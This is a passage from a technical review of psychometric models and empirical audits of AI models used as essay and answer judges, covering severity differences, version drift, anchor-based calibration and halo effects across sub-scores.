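A severe judge has a negative bias, and an inconsistent judge has a large spread. Suppose an essay's ideal rating is 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, and two judges each have a spread of 0.5. The judge with no bias will give the essay a 3 about 79% of the time, while the judge with a bias of −1 will give it a 2 about as often.

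Adding judges makes the ideal rating more certain, but the standard error of the student's ability can't fall below what it would be if the ideal ratings were known. For example, on one question from a Florida mathematics test, two raters gave the same score to 554 of 557 responses, so the second score added almost no information about the students.

Patz and colleagues also simulated 500 students whose ratings had this kind of dependence. The basic model's 95% interval for the variance in ability was 2.82 to 3.89, which missed the true value of 4. The hierarchical model's interval, 3.12 to 5.40, was wider and included it. The test favoured the hierarchical model because that model had generated the data, but it shows how the basic model fails when the dependence is present.

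Uto and Ueno object that the hierarchical model has too many unknowns, because every essay needs its own ideal rating. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* gives formulas for counting parameters. With 100 students, 5 tasks, 10 raters and 5 score categories, the basic model has 118 and the hierarchical model has 640. These counts overstate the difference somewhat, because the hierarchical model constrains its 500 ideal ratings by tying them to ability and difficulty. Another problem is that a borderline essay may not have one ideal rating. Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, suggested including every possible rating, with the probability that each is ideal.

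For AI panels, the more serious limitation is that the ideal rating is a consensus among the judges. The model assumes that judges' errors are independent once the ideal rating is fixed, so it counts any error they share as part of the ideal rating.

### Judges that change over time

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for each period, such as a day, and links each period to the one before:

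severity in period t ~ Normal(severity in period t−1, rater's drift)

The second term in the brackets is a standard deviation, which is close to zero for a stable rater and larger for one whose severity changes a lot. Linking the periods makes the estimates more accurate, but each rater has to score several answers in every period. The model is best suited to gradual change. When a provider replaces an AI judge overnight, it is probably simpler to treat the new version as a new judge.

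Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, model the order in which raters work. In simplified form, the log-odds for the t-th answer that a rater scores are:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = sharpness at position t × (quality − rater's bias at position t − item and threshold terms)

rater's bias at position t ~ Normal(carry-over × quality of the previous answer, rater's own variance)

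A positive carry-over means the rater is harsher after a good answer. Sharpness follows a smooth curve shared by all raters, so it can rise with practice and fall with fatigue.

Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on 100 people who each rated 10 odours. Sharpness rose by more than a quarter between the first odour and the eighth or ninth, but rating order explained little overall. A generalised many-facet model scored 11,158.7 on a measure of predictive accuracy where lower is better. Adding interactions among raters, odours and questions lowered this to 9,659.8, and then adding order effects lowered it only to 9,646.0.

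The dynamic model may be even less useful for AI judges, although Mignemi and colleagues suggest using it to compare human and AI ratings. A judge that scores each answer in a separate request has no access to the previous one, so carry-over from one rating to the next is a realistic concern only when a judge scores several answers in one prompt or conversation. In that case, the analyst must record the order of the answers.

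### Generalisability theory

The models so far estimate the habits of individual judges. Generalisability theory instead asks how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as students, tasks and judges. It works directly in points and has two stages. A generalisability study estimates the variance from each source, and a decision study uses those estimates to forecast the reliability of other designs. In a simple version that Patz and colleagues describe, the forecast is:

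reliability = ability variance / (ability variance + task variance / number of tasks + judge variance / (number of tasks × number of judges))

Suppose the ability variance is 1 and the other two are 0.6 and 0.9, as in the essay example. Ten judges marking one essay give a reliability of 0.59, while two judges marking each of five essays give 0.83 with the same number of ratings. Using 100 judges would raise the reliability of a single essay to only 0.62. The theory can therefore help decide whether to pay for more judges or more answers, and the same calculation works for AI judges.

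Generalisability theory doesn't show which judge is strict. In *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of tests for managers, the Rasch analysis placed five raters between −1.01 and −0.33 logits. Generalisability theory would summarise that spread as a single variance. The theory's forecasts also assume that new judges resemble the existing ones and make independent errors, so adding a slightly different version of a judge already on the panel would probably help less than the formula predicts.

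### Dawid and Skene's model

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model for when several judges categorize the same items and nobody knows the correct categories. It assumes that each item has one true category. Each judge has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label for each true category. The categories needn't have an order, so the model suits labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" as well as scores.

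If the matrices are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true category:

P(true category, given the labels) is proportional to P(true category) × the product, over judges, of P(judge's label, given the true category)

Suppose half of all answers are good. Two lenient judges each pass 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, while a third passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If the lenient judges pass an answer and the third fails it, the weight for "good" is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and the weight for "bad" is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.441. The answer wins the vote two to one but has only a 16% chance of being good.

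In practice the matrices are unknown too. The usual method starts with a guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's matrix. It then recalculates the probabilities of the true categories from those matrices, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

A full confusion matrix can describe almost any rating habit, but it has 20 free probabilities per judge on a 5-point scale and 90 on a 10-point scale. The hierarchical rater model uses the same kind of matrix but describes it with only a bias and a spread. Dawid and Skene's model treats all answers in a category as equally hard to judge. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) instead gives each student response its own difficulty, by treating the AI grader as Rasch's test-taker and the response as the question.

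Finally, the model multiplies the judges' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent within each true category. If the two lenient judges above were copies of each other, the second would add no information, and the chance that the answer is good would be 12.5%, not 16%.

### Choosing a model

| Model | Effect it captures | Design it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised many-facet model | Differences in sharpness, severity and use of the scale | Judges with many answers in common, ideally 100 or more |
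| Graded response model for prompt versions | Changes in sharpness and thresholds when the wording changes | The same answers scored with every version of the prompt |
| Judge-specific thresholds or centrality weight | Central tendency and its opposite, a preference for extreme scores | Answers across the full range of quality, so that judges use every category |
| Unfolding model | Preferences that peak at an ideal point | Many judges and answers, with varied amounts of the feature in question |
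| Hierarchical rater model | Dependence between ratings of the same answer | Several answers per student or system, some with more than one judge |
| Severity drift model | Gradual change in a judge's severity | Several answers per judge in every period |
| Dynamic model | Carry-over from the previous answer, and practice or fatigue | A record of the rating order, preferably with different orders for different judges |
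| Generalisability theory | The share of score variance from each source | Several judges and tasks, preferably fully crossed |
| Dawid and Skene's model | Each judge's pattern of mistaken labels | At least three judges with independent errors, and many answers in each category |

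## How much do AI judges differ in severity, and can the difference be corrected?

AI judges can differ in severity by more than a fifth of the scoring scale, even when they agree equally well with people about which answers are better. An analyst can remove most of a judge's average error with a small set of human-scored answers. But the judge will still misjudge individual answers, and each new version of the judge needs a new correction.

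### Twelve judges and 977 essays

The most detailed evidence is Sunkavalli's audit of August 2026, which tested models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the Qwen family. Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data, which makes it harder to mistake a chance pattern for a finding. The models scored 977 Brazilian essays written as practice for ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. ENEM markers give up to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40, for a maximum of 1,000. The table shows how far each judge's average score was from the average of the human scores published with the essays.

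| Judge | Average difference from human scores (points) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
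| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick have the same correlation with the human scores, but Sonnet gives 149 fewer points on average. The largest gap, between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6, is 219 points. This is about 44 points per criterion, or slightly more than one step of the rubric.

Because every judge scored every essay three times, Sunkavalli could also divide the variance in total scores among its sources. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%, and differences in the judges' severity for 16.7%. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, and 7.8% from judges giving the same essay different scores on different attempts. Differences between topics accounted for 3.5%, and judges being stricter on some topics than on others for 1.0%. The standard deviation was 64 points for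 severity, 59 for disagreements about particular essays and 43 for repeated attempts. The 56.7% includes any error that all twelve judges made on the same essays, as well as differences in quality.

The table's zero point, which is set by the human scores, is less certain than the differences between judges. The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the dataset has one set of scores per essay with no record of who gave it. Official examiners might be stricter or more lenient than these raters. But measuring each judge from the panel's average instead gives the same order and the same 219-point range. The judges had to reply within 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, so they could not reason in writing before scoring. Judges that reason first might differ less, or differently.

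### Are human raters closer together?

Sunkavalli compared eleven AI judges with trained human raters on 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 scoring competition. The essays came in four sets, and two raters had scored each essay independently. The two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the set, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient AI judges was 15% to 33%. A gap between the extremes of eleven judges is naturally wider than a gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The AI judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'. All eleven judges were stricter than the human raters on all four sets.

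Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten models and two certified human raters score 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students of Chinese. On overall quality, the two people were 0.61 logits apart, at −0.81 and −0.20. The models varied far more than these two well-matched raters, with a spread of 1.62 logits from ChatGPT 3.5 at −0.37 to Gemini 2.0 at 1.25. But the human raters for TestDaF were more than four logits apart, so AI judges probably don't always vary more than people, although logits from separate studies aren't strictly comparable.

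In the study by Jiao and colleagues, one of the two human raters gave the models scored examples and guidance, so the models were not independent of that rater. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), also warns against using such a small sample to rank models.

Most essay studies find that AI judges are stricter than people on average, but there are substantial exceptions. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports models that gave lower scores than human raters, in some cases by more than 1.5 points on a 5-point scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) tested 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,000 school essays scored from 1 to 6. Twelve models were stricter than the human raters and six were more lenient, with average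 errors from −0.49 to +0.28 points. DeepSeek's V4-Flash was almost exactly neutral, while V4-Pro, from the same family, was the most lenient.

*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) reports the clearest case of leniency. Science teachers watched three videos of lessons and wrote about the students' ideas and how the teacher responded to them. Three people, an older machine-learning system and GPT-4 then marked each response as adequate or not. GPT-4 was more lenient than the human raters by about 1.2 logits on the question about students' ideas and about 6 logits on the question about the teacher. With a gap of 6 logits, a response that a person is equally likely to mark adequate or inadequate has a more than 99% chance of being marked adequate by GPT-4. A gap that large suggests that GPT-4 was applying a different standard,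 rather than the same standard more leniently. The older system was stricter than all three people, so the leniency was not a general feature of machine scoring.

### Severity depends on the task

A judge's severity can also change with the wording of the rubric. Sunkavalli had eleven judges score some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric. In Portuguese, the order of severity barely changed, with about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapping places (Kendall's tau = 0.89). In English, about 12 pairs swapped (tau = 0.56). The English result failed the audit's robustness test, so the large spread in severity among judges of English essays is better established than their exact order.

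Severity also depends on the rubric's format. When the judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some became stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Severity also varied between languages and datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge in Portuguese but sixth of eleven in English, where Haiku 4.5 was strictest.

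Even within one task, a judge can be lenient on one criterion and strict on another. In the study of Chinese writing, DeepSeek V3 was 0.30 logits more lenient than the average rater on task completion and 0.54 logits stricter on language use. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper on English essays, describes an AI judge that matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions. Measuring a judge's severity on one rubric and applying the correction to another is therefore risky.

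### Does severity change which judge looks best?

Developers often choose a judge by its agreement with human scores. A common measure in essay scoring is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Unlike correlation, kappa usually falls when a judge is too strict or too lenient, so correcting for severity might change how the judges rank.

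Sunkavalli tested this by estimating each judge's severity on half of the Brazilian essays and subtracting it from the judge's scores on the other half. The correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. Sunkavalli then shuffled the corrections among the judges many times to see how large a reversal chance alone could produce. A reversal had to exceed 0.107 to stand out from the shuffled results, so the test gave no convincing evidence that severity distorts the choice of judge.

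However, the judges' kappas on the full set of essays ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38, so the test could have detected only reversals that spanned about half of that range. The test also covered the ranking of the judges, not the ranking of the essays they mark.

### When one offset is not enough

The simplest correction for a strict judge is to add the same number of points to every score. This works only if the judge is equally strict with weak and strong answers. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Across all essays, they averaged about 88 points below the human score. Adding 88 points to every score would put the weakest fifth 150 points too high on average and leave the strongest fifth 128 points too low.

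Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the judge were perfect. Suppose that 60% of the variance in human scores reflects real differences in quality and the rest is marking error. Essays that a person scored 200 points above average would really be about 120 points above average, because more of them were marked too high than too low. A perfect judge would score them 120 points above average and appear 80 points too harsh. The same judge would appear about 80 points too generous on essays that a person scored 200 points below average.

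With two independent human raters, an analyst can avoid the illusion by grouping the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judge with the other rater. The second rater's errors are unrelated to the grouping, so in the example that rater's scores for the top group would also average 120 points above the mean, and a perfect judge would show no gap. Sunkavalli made this comparison on the four English sets. On two of them, all eleven judges were still relatively harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth, which contained long narratives, most judges were relatively more generous to better essays. The effect is real but depends on the test, and the Brazilian figures for it are probably too high.

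Rangel and Davalos found a similar compression in all 18 models. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 made up 97% of the models' scores but 85% of the human ones, and the median model's scores were only 0.62 times as spread out as the human scores. Marking error widens the spread of human scores, but probably not by enough to explain this. Agreement between human raters on these essays was 0.745. If that is roughly the share of variance that is not error, removing the error would shrink the spread to about √0.745, or 0.86, times its original size. A model's average error may not reveal compression. Kimi-K2.6 had an average error of only −0.01 points but compressed the scale like the others.

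### What changes when the judge is updated

A judge's severity can change in either direction when the provider releases a new version of the model. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6. Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. Llama 4 Maverick was 71 points stricter than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 was 19 points stricter than Opus 4.5. If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores, even if its students wrote as well as before.

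Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same. All the judges ran on one platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the audit can't separate changes in a model from changes in how the platform ran it.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem with open-weight models, which they could hold fixed. They compared older and newer versions of three models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Each update produced a different kind of change:

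- Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. This was mostly a shift in the average, which calibration can correct.
- Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Over the whole pool, the change in the average was too small to distinguish from zero.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific critique of each one, but no rescaling can recover differences between identical scores.

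Calibration was limited even for Qwen. A straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how much proposals' scores changed. Three updates are too few to estimate how common each kind of change is, but they show that newer judges are not always harsher.

### How much can anchors correct?

Anchors let an analyst estimate a judge's average error and subtract it from new scores. After the registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested this by drawing anchors at random and correcting the scores of 400 other essays. The table gives the average results for the Brazilian panel. Typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between a judge's scores and the human scores (the root mean square).

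| Correction | Anchors | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average error | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average error | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average error | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and stretch the scale | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

A short calculation explains why the benefit levels off so quickly. Let σ be the standard deviation of a judge's disagreements with the human scores after removing the average error. An average over n anchors estimates the offset with a standard error of σ/√n, so the typical error after correction is about:

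√(σ² + σ²/n)

With σ at 159 points, the formula gives 167, 162 and 160 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, the same as in the table. Even unlimited anchors would leave an error of 159 points. Some of that is error in the human scores, but we can't tell from the data how much.

Correcting a judge with too few anchors could do harm. According to the formula, an offset estimated from ten anchors has a standard error of about 50 points. Three of the twelve judges had average errors smaller than that, so correcting them with ten anchors would probably make them less accurate. With 100 anchors, the standard error falls to 16 points, which is smaller than every judge's average error.

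More flexible corrections need more anchors. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the typical error to 154 points, but the improvement was within the uncertainty of the test. Matching the whole distribution, so that a judge's top tenth of scores becomes the human top tenth, overfitted the anchors. Rangel and Davalos had a similar result when they used 100 human-scored essays to redraw the boundaries between a judge's scores. Their best model's kappa fell from 0.575 to 0.538, because a judge that gives only whole numbers leaves few places to put a boundary. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 anchors, and that showing the judge the same human-rated examples in its prompt worked better.

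A correction can also look better than it is if the test compares only averages. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), four methods all brought a strict judge's average to within 0.08 points of the human average, but giving every answer the average human score would also pass that test. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) used 32 anchors to align the judges' score distributions with human ones, and checked that this did not lower the judges' correlation with human scores. That check matters because two sets of scores can have identical distributions and still differ on every answer.

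Even after calibration, an AI judge can put many essays on the wrong side of a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 for the Brazilian essays and tested Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Without correction, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on Nova Lite's, and 1% did the reverse. Calibrating with 100 anchors reduced these false fails to 10% but raised false passes to 16%, so the total error fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the twelve judges was fit to make pass or fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

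### Why repetition does not help much

Asking the same judge several times and averaging its scores makes them more stable, but doesn't necessarily correct the judge's severity. The scores were already fairly stable. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one attempt, and the other three needed two. This reliability measures whether a judge would give the same scores again, not whether the scores are right.

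Averaging more attempts would barely reduce the error. The typical error of 191 points is for the average of three attempts, and the variance between attempts was 1,877. By a rough calculation, the typical error would be about 194 points with one attempt and about 189 with an unlimited number. Between 38% and 100% of the variation between attempts, depending on the judge, came from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting the temperature to zero removes that part without repeated attempts, and it changed the judges' average severity by no more than 9 points.

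On the English essays, where Sunkavalli could compare the judges with a second trained person, the best judge was less accurate than the person on three of the four sets and slightly more accurate on the fourth. More recent models may do better. On 50 of the essays in the study by Rangel and Davalos, Claude Fable 5.1 reached a kappa of 0.75, about the same as the agreement between human raters. With so few essays, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85.

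### Monitoring a judge with anchors

If a chatbot's scores suddenly fall, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes telling these apart by having the judge also score a fixed set of anchors. The anchors don't change with the chatbot, so any change in their scores must come from the judge.

A few anchors are enough to detect a large change, because the analyst can compare each answer's old and new scores. If the change varies between essays with a standard deviation of 50 points, its average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 points. A shift of 133 points would be obvious, but one of 19 points could easily be chance. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. Recalibrating with 100 anchors after the change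 from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reduced the false drop of 133 points to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of cases.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scores to help developers decide what to do after they detect a change in a judge. The audit checks for the most serious problem first. If the new judge gives most answers the same score, or hardly distinguishes good anchors from flawed ones, the developer should not use it. If it ranks the answers differently, by more than repeated scoring by the same version would explain, the developer should rescore the old answers or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, calibration is enough.

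Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on new models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended calibration. In a larger pool, the two versions had put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, and calibration reduced this to 19%. The anchors must also resemble the answers the judge will score. Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool.

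### Human anchors have rater effects too

If the human ratings used to anchor a correction contain errors, those errors carry over into the corrected scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to 6,312 human ratings that OpenAI researchers had collected to compare methods of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7. Some were consistently lenient, others were consistently strict, and one was strict and mostly used the middle of the scale. Agreement between raters was modest, with kappas from 0.31 to 0.50.

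By average score, T5 was the best of the AI systems, but after adjustment for these habits, two smaller models trained on human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Strict raters had scored one of these smaller models, which lowered its average. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted their statistical model to each system separately because they could not fit a single one to all of them, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. They call the study a proof of concept, and the new ranking is better taken as evidence that rater effects can matter than as a corrected result.

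The choice of human raters can matter as much as the choice of judge. Cong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between their seven largest AI judges and the three experts, but it fell to 0.41 when they included all eight human raters. Using the full group as anchors would have made the same AI scores look much worse.

Calibrating a judge to human scores can also reproduce the raters' biases. In the essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, human scores correlated with length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the median model. Using 100 human-scored essays, they combined the average of the three best models with essay length and reached a kappa of 0.758, slightly above the agreement between human raters. Length alone reached 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models. Longer essays may really be better, but the raters may also have rewarded length itself, and agreement with their scores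 can't distinguish the two. Rangel and Davalos therefore advise against using length to score essays when the decision is important.

A better set of anchors would have scores from several experts who marked enough of the same essays to estimate each expert's severity. An analyst could then correct the anchors before using them to correct the judge. The Brazilian essays don't allow this, since nobody recorded who marked them.

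## Do AI judges let one overall impression colour every sub-score?

AI judges do let one overall impression colour their sub-scores to some extent. When an AI judge scores an essay on several criteria at once, its sub-scores rise and fall together more than the essay's estimated quality explains. Trained human raters do this too, and there is no good evidence that AI judges do it more. Scoring each criterion in a separate call weakens the effect but doesn't clearly make the scores more accurate.

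### True and illusory halo

Good writers tend to be good at several things, so an essay with a clear argument often has few grammatical errors too. This real overlap is called true halo. Illusory halo is the extra similarity between scores that comes from the rater. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three causes from earlier research. A rater may apply a general impression to every criterion, let one striking feature such as neat handwriting dominate, or fail to see how the criteria differ. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar tendency, "criteria entanglement", in which AI judges give similar scores across criteria even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them.

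Correlating the sub-scores can't separate the two kinds of halo. Suppose a judge's scores for fluency and accuracy correlate at 0.6. The two qualities may themselves correlate at 0.6 in these answers, with no illusory halo. Or they may correlate at 0.2, while the judge adds to both scores an overall impression that is unrelated to either quality and has the same variance as each. The correlation is then (0.2 + 1) / (1 + 1), which is also 0.6. Random error lowers the correlation, so a judge with noisier scores can appear to have less halo than a more consistent one.

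In Sunkavalli's audit, the average correlation between sub-scores on the Brazilian essays ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the twelve AI judges and was 0.64 for the human scores. The sub-scores correlate mostly because good essays are good in several ways.

One solution is to collect more data. If ordinary raters' sub-scores correlate with each other more strongly than experts' do, the difference suggests illusory halo, although experts may show it too. Another option is to have a different rater score each criterion, which is expensive with human raters. The three methods below need only ordinary scores.

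### Correlating the residuals

This method removes each essay's overall quality and then checks whether a judge's remaining errors are correlated across criteria. The analyst fits the many-facet Rasch model and calculates a residual for every score. For each judge, the analyst then correlates the residuals for each pair of criteria across all the essays and averages those correlations. Here are invented residuals for two judges.

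| Answer | Judge A, fluency | Judge A, accuracy | Judge B, fluency | Judge B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.9 | | 0 | |

When Judge A overrates an answer's fluency, it usually overrates the answer's accuracy too. Judge B's errors on the two criteria are unrelated.

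A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because a judge that correctly recognised an essay as copied might lower every sub-score. The model also assumes that each essay has a single level of quality. If good grammar and good spelling go together more closely than either goes with a good argument, the residuals for the grammar and spelling scores can correlate even for a perfect judge.

The most serious gap is that the residuals don't reveal halo shared by the whole panel, which Eckes and Jin call a "common rater halo effect". Like any other shared bias, it becomes part of the essay's estimated quality.

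### Looking for profiles that are too even

A judge with a strong halo effect gives similar sub-scores, such as 4, 4 and 4, so its scores may be too predictable. Infit and outfit, which compare the size of a judge's residuals with the size the statistical model predicts, should then fall below 1. In Sunkavalli's audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, a sign that the sub-scores were far from independent.

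But halo can also push these statistics above 1. Suppose an answer has a quality of 0 and a judge gives it the middle score, 1 out of 2, on each of three criteria. If the criteria are equally difficult and the thresholds are −1 and +1, the model's expected scores are also all 1, and outfit for this answer is 0. If the difficulties are instead −2, 0 and +2, the expected scores are about 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3, and outfit for the same three middle scores is 1.4. Halo can therefore make a judge look too predictable when the criteria are similar in difficulty and erratic when they differ widely.

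Winsteps suggests a more targeted check for cases where the analyst knows the order in which a rater scored the criteria:

1. Estimate the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters from the first criterion alone.
2. Hold those estimates fixed, and give every other criterion the difficulty of the first.
3. Fit all the scores again and look for the raters with the lowest infit and outfit.

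Raters whose later scores are easiest to predict from their score on the first criterion are the most likely to have carried an impression over. This is easy to check in an AI judge because it writes its sub-scores in a known order. But we can't tell from this check whether the later scores follow the first because of halo or because the qualities really go together.

### Sorting raters into two classes

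Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, proposed a model that divides raters into a normal class and a halo class. Normal raters treat some criteria as harder than others, while halo raters score as if every criterion were the same:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − severity − (1 − x) × (criterion difficulty + criterion's threshold_k) − x × (general difficulty + general threshold_k)

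For a normal rater, x is 0 and the equation reduces to the ordinary Rasch model. For a halo rater, x is 1 and the criterion has no effect. The software compares how probable each rater's scores are under the two versions to estimate the probability that the rater is a halo rater.

With criterion difficulties of −2, 0 and +2, a normal rater would produce the flat profile from the last example about 4% of the time, and a halo rater about 19% of the time. If both classes were equally likely beforehand, seeing this profile once would raise the probability of halo to about 82%. If the criteria were equally difficult, both classes would produce the profile equally often, so it wouldn't help distinguish them.

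In Jin and Chiu's simulations, the model classified more than 99% of raters correctly. Eckes and Jin then applied it to two sets of essays from TestDaF, the German language test. In the first set, which had three criteria, it gave no clear evidence of halo in any of the 18 raters. In the second, which had nine, it flagged three of the 12 raters for halo, each with a probability of at least 0.95. But it fitted neither set better than the ordinary model, and correcting for halo moved examinees only about one place in the rankings on average. Most of the criteria were similar in difficulty, which makes halo raters hard to identify.

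This model can also miss halo, because it detects only raters whose scores don't reflect the usual differences in difficulty between criteria. A judge might always mark grammar more strictly than content, as the rest of the panel does, and still raise both scores when an essay makes a good overall impression, so its average profile would look normal. AI judges can also have their own pattern of strictness across criteria, which fits neither class. And if no judge's scores reflected the differences between criteria, the model would estimate that the criteria were equally difficult and treat the similar scores as true halo.

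### How a comparison with human raters reversed

Sunkavalli used residual correlations to test whether AI judges show more halo than trained people. The registered comparison used the Brazilian essays for the AI judges and two sets of American school essays for the human raters, because only the American sets had separate sub-scores from two identified raters. The average residual correlation was 0.264 for the AI judges, and the pooled figure for the human raters was 0.148. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the 0.10 threshold Sunkavalli had set.

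The two groups had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven AI judges score the American essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set, which reversed the earlier result.

| Comparison | AI judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and rubrics | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
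| Same essays and rubric, first set | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and rubric, second set | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge now showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The human ratings had not changed, but their residual correlations had risen from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the statistical model now included the AI judges' scores.

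The correlation between a rater's residuals on different sub-scores can change with the number of raters, even if the halo effect stays the same. Suppose each rater's overall impression of an essay varies around its true quality with a variance of 1, and each of four sub-scores has an independent error with a variance of 1. With two raters, each supplies half of the evidence about the essay's quality, so the estimate includes much of each rater's impression, and the correlation is 0.27. With thirteen raters, each has little influence on the estimate, and the correlation is 0.47.

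A rater's residual correlation therefore also depends on the essays, the criteria and the other raters in the model, so comparing two raters makes sense only when these are the same.

Even the matched comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the human raters, because eleven of the thirteen raters were AI judges and the estimates of quality mostly reflected what those judges had in common. Any halo the AI judges shared would have been counted as quality, while any overall impression that only the two people shared would have been counted as halo. A better test would use equal numbers of people and AI judges, or estimate quality from a separate group of experts.

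Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. The matched comparison was not in the registered plan. Sunkavalli ran it after seeing the original result, when a reviewer pointed out that the instruments differed. If the original test had found no excess halo among AI judges, perhaps nobody would have asked for a second one.

### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

When an AI judge gives all its sub-scores in one reply, it generates each new score with the earlier ones in its context. The simplest remedy is to ask for one criterion at a time. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 Brazilian essays. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease.

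This is encouraging, but separate calls don't prevent a judge from forming the same overall impression each time it reads the essay. Part of the drop in correlation may also come from chance, because a random lapse in a single reply can affect every sub-score, while a lapse in one of five separate replies affects only one. That would lower the correlation without making any score more accurate.

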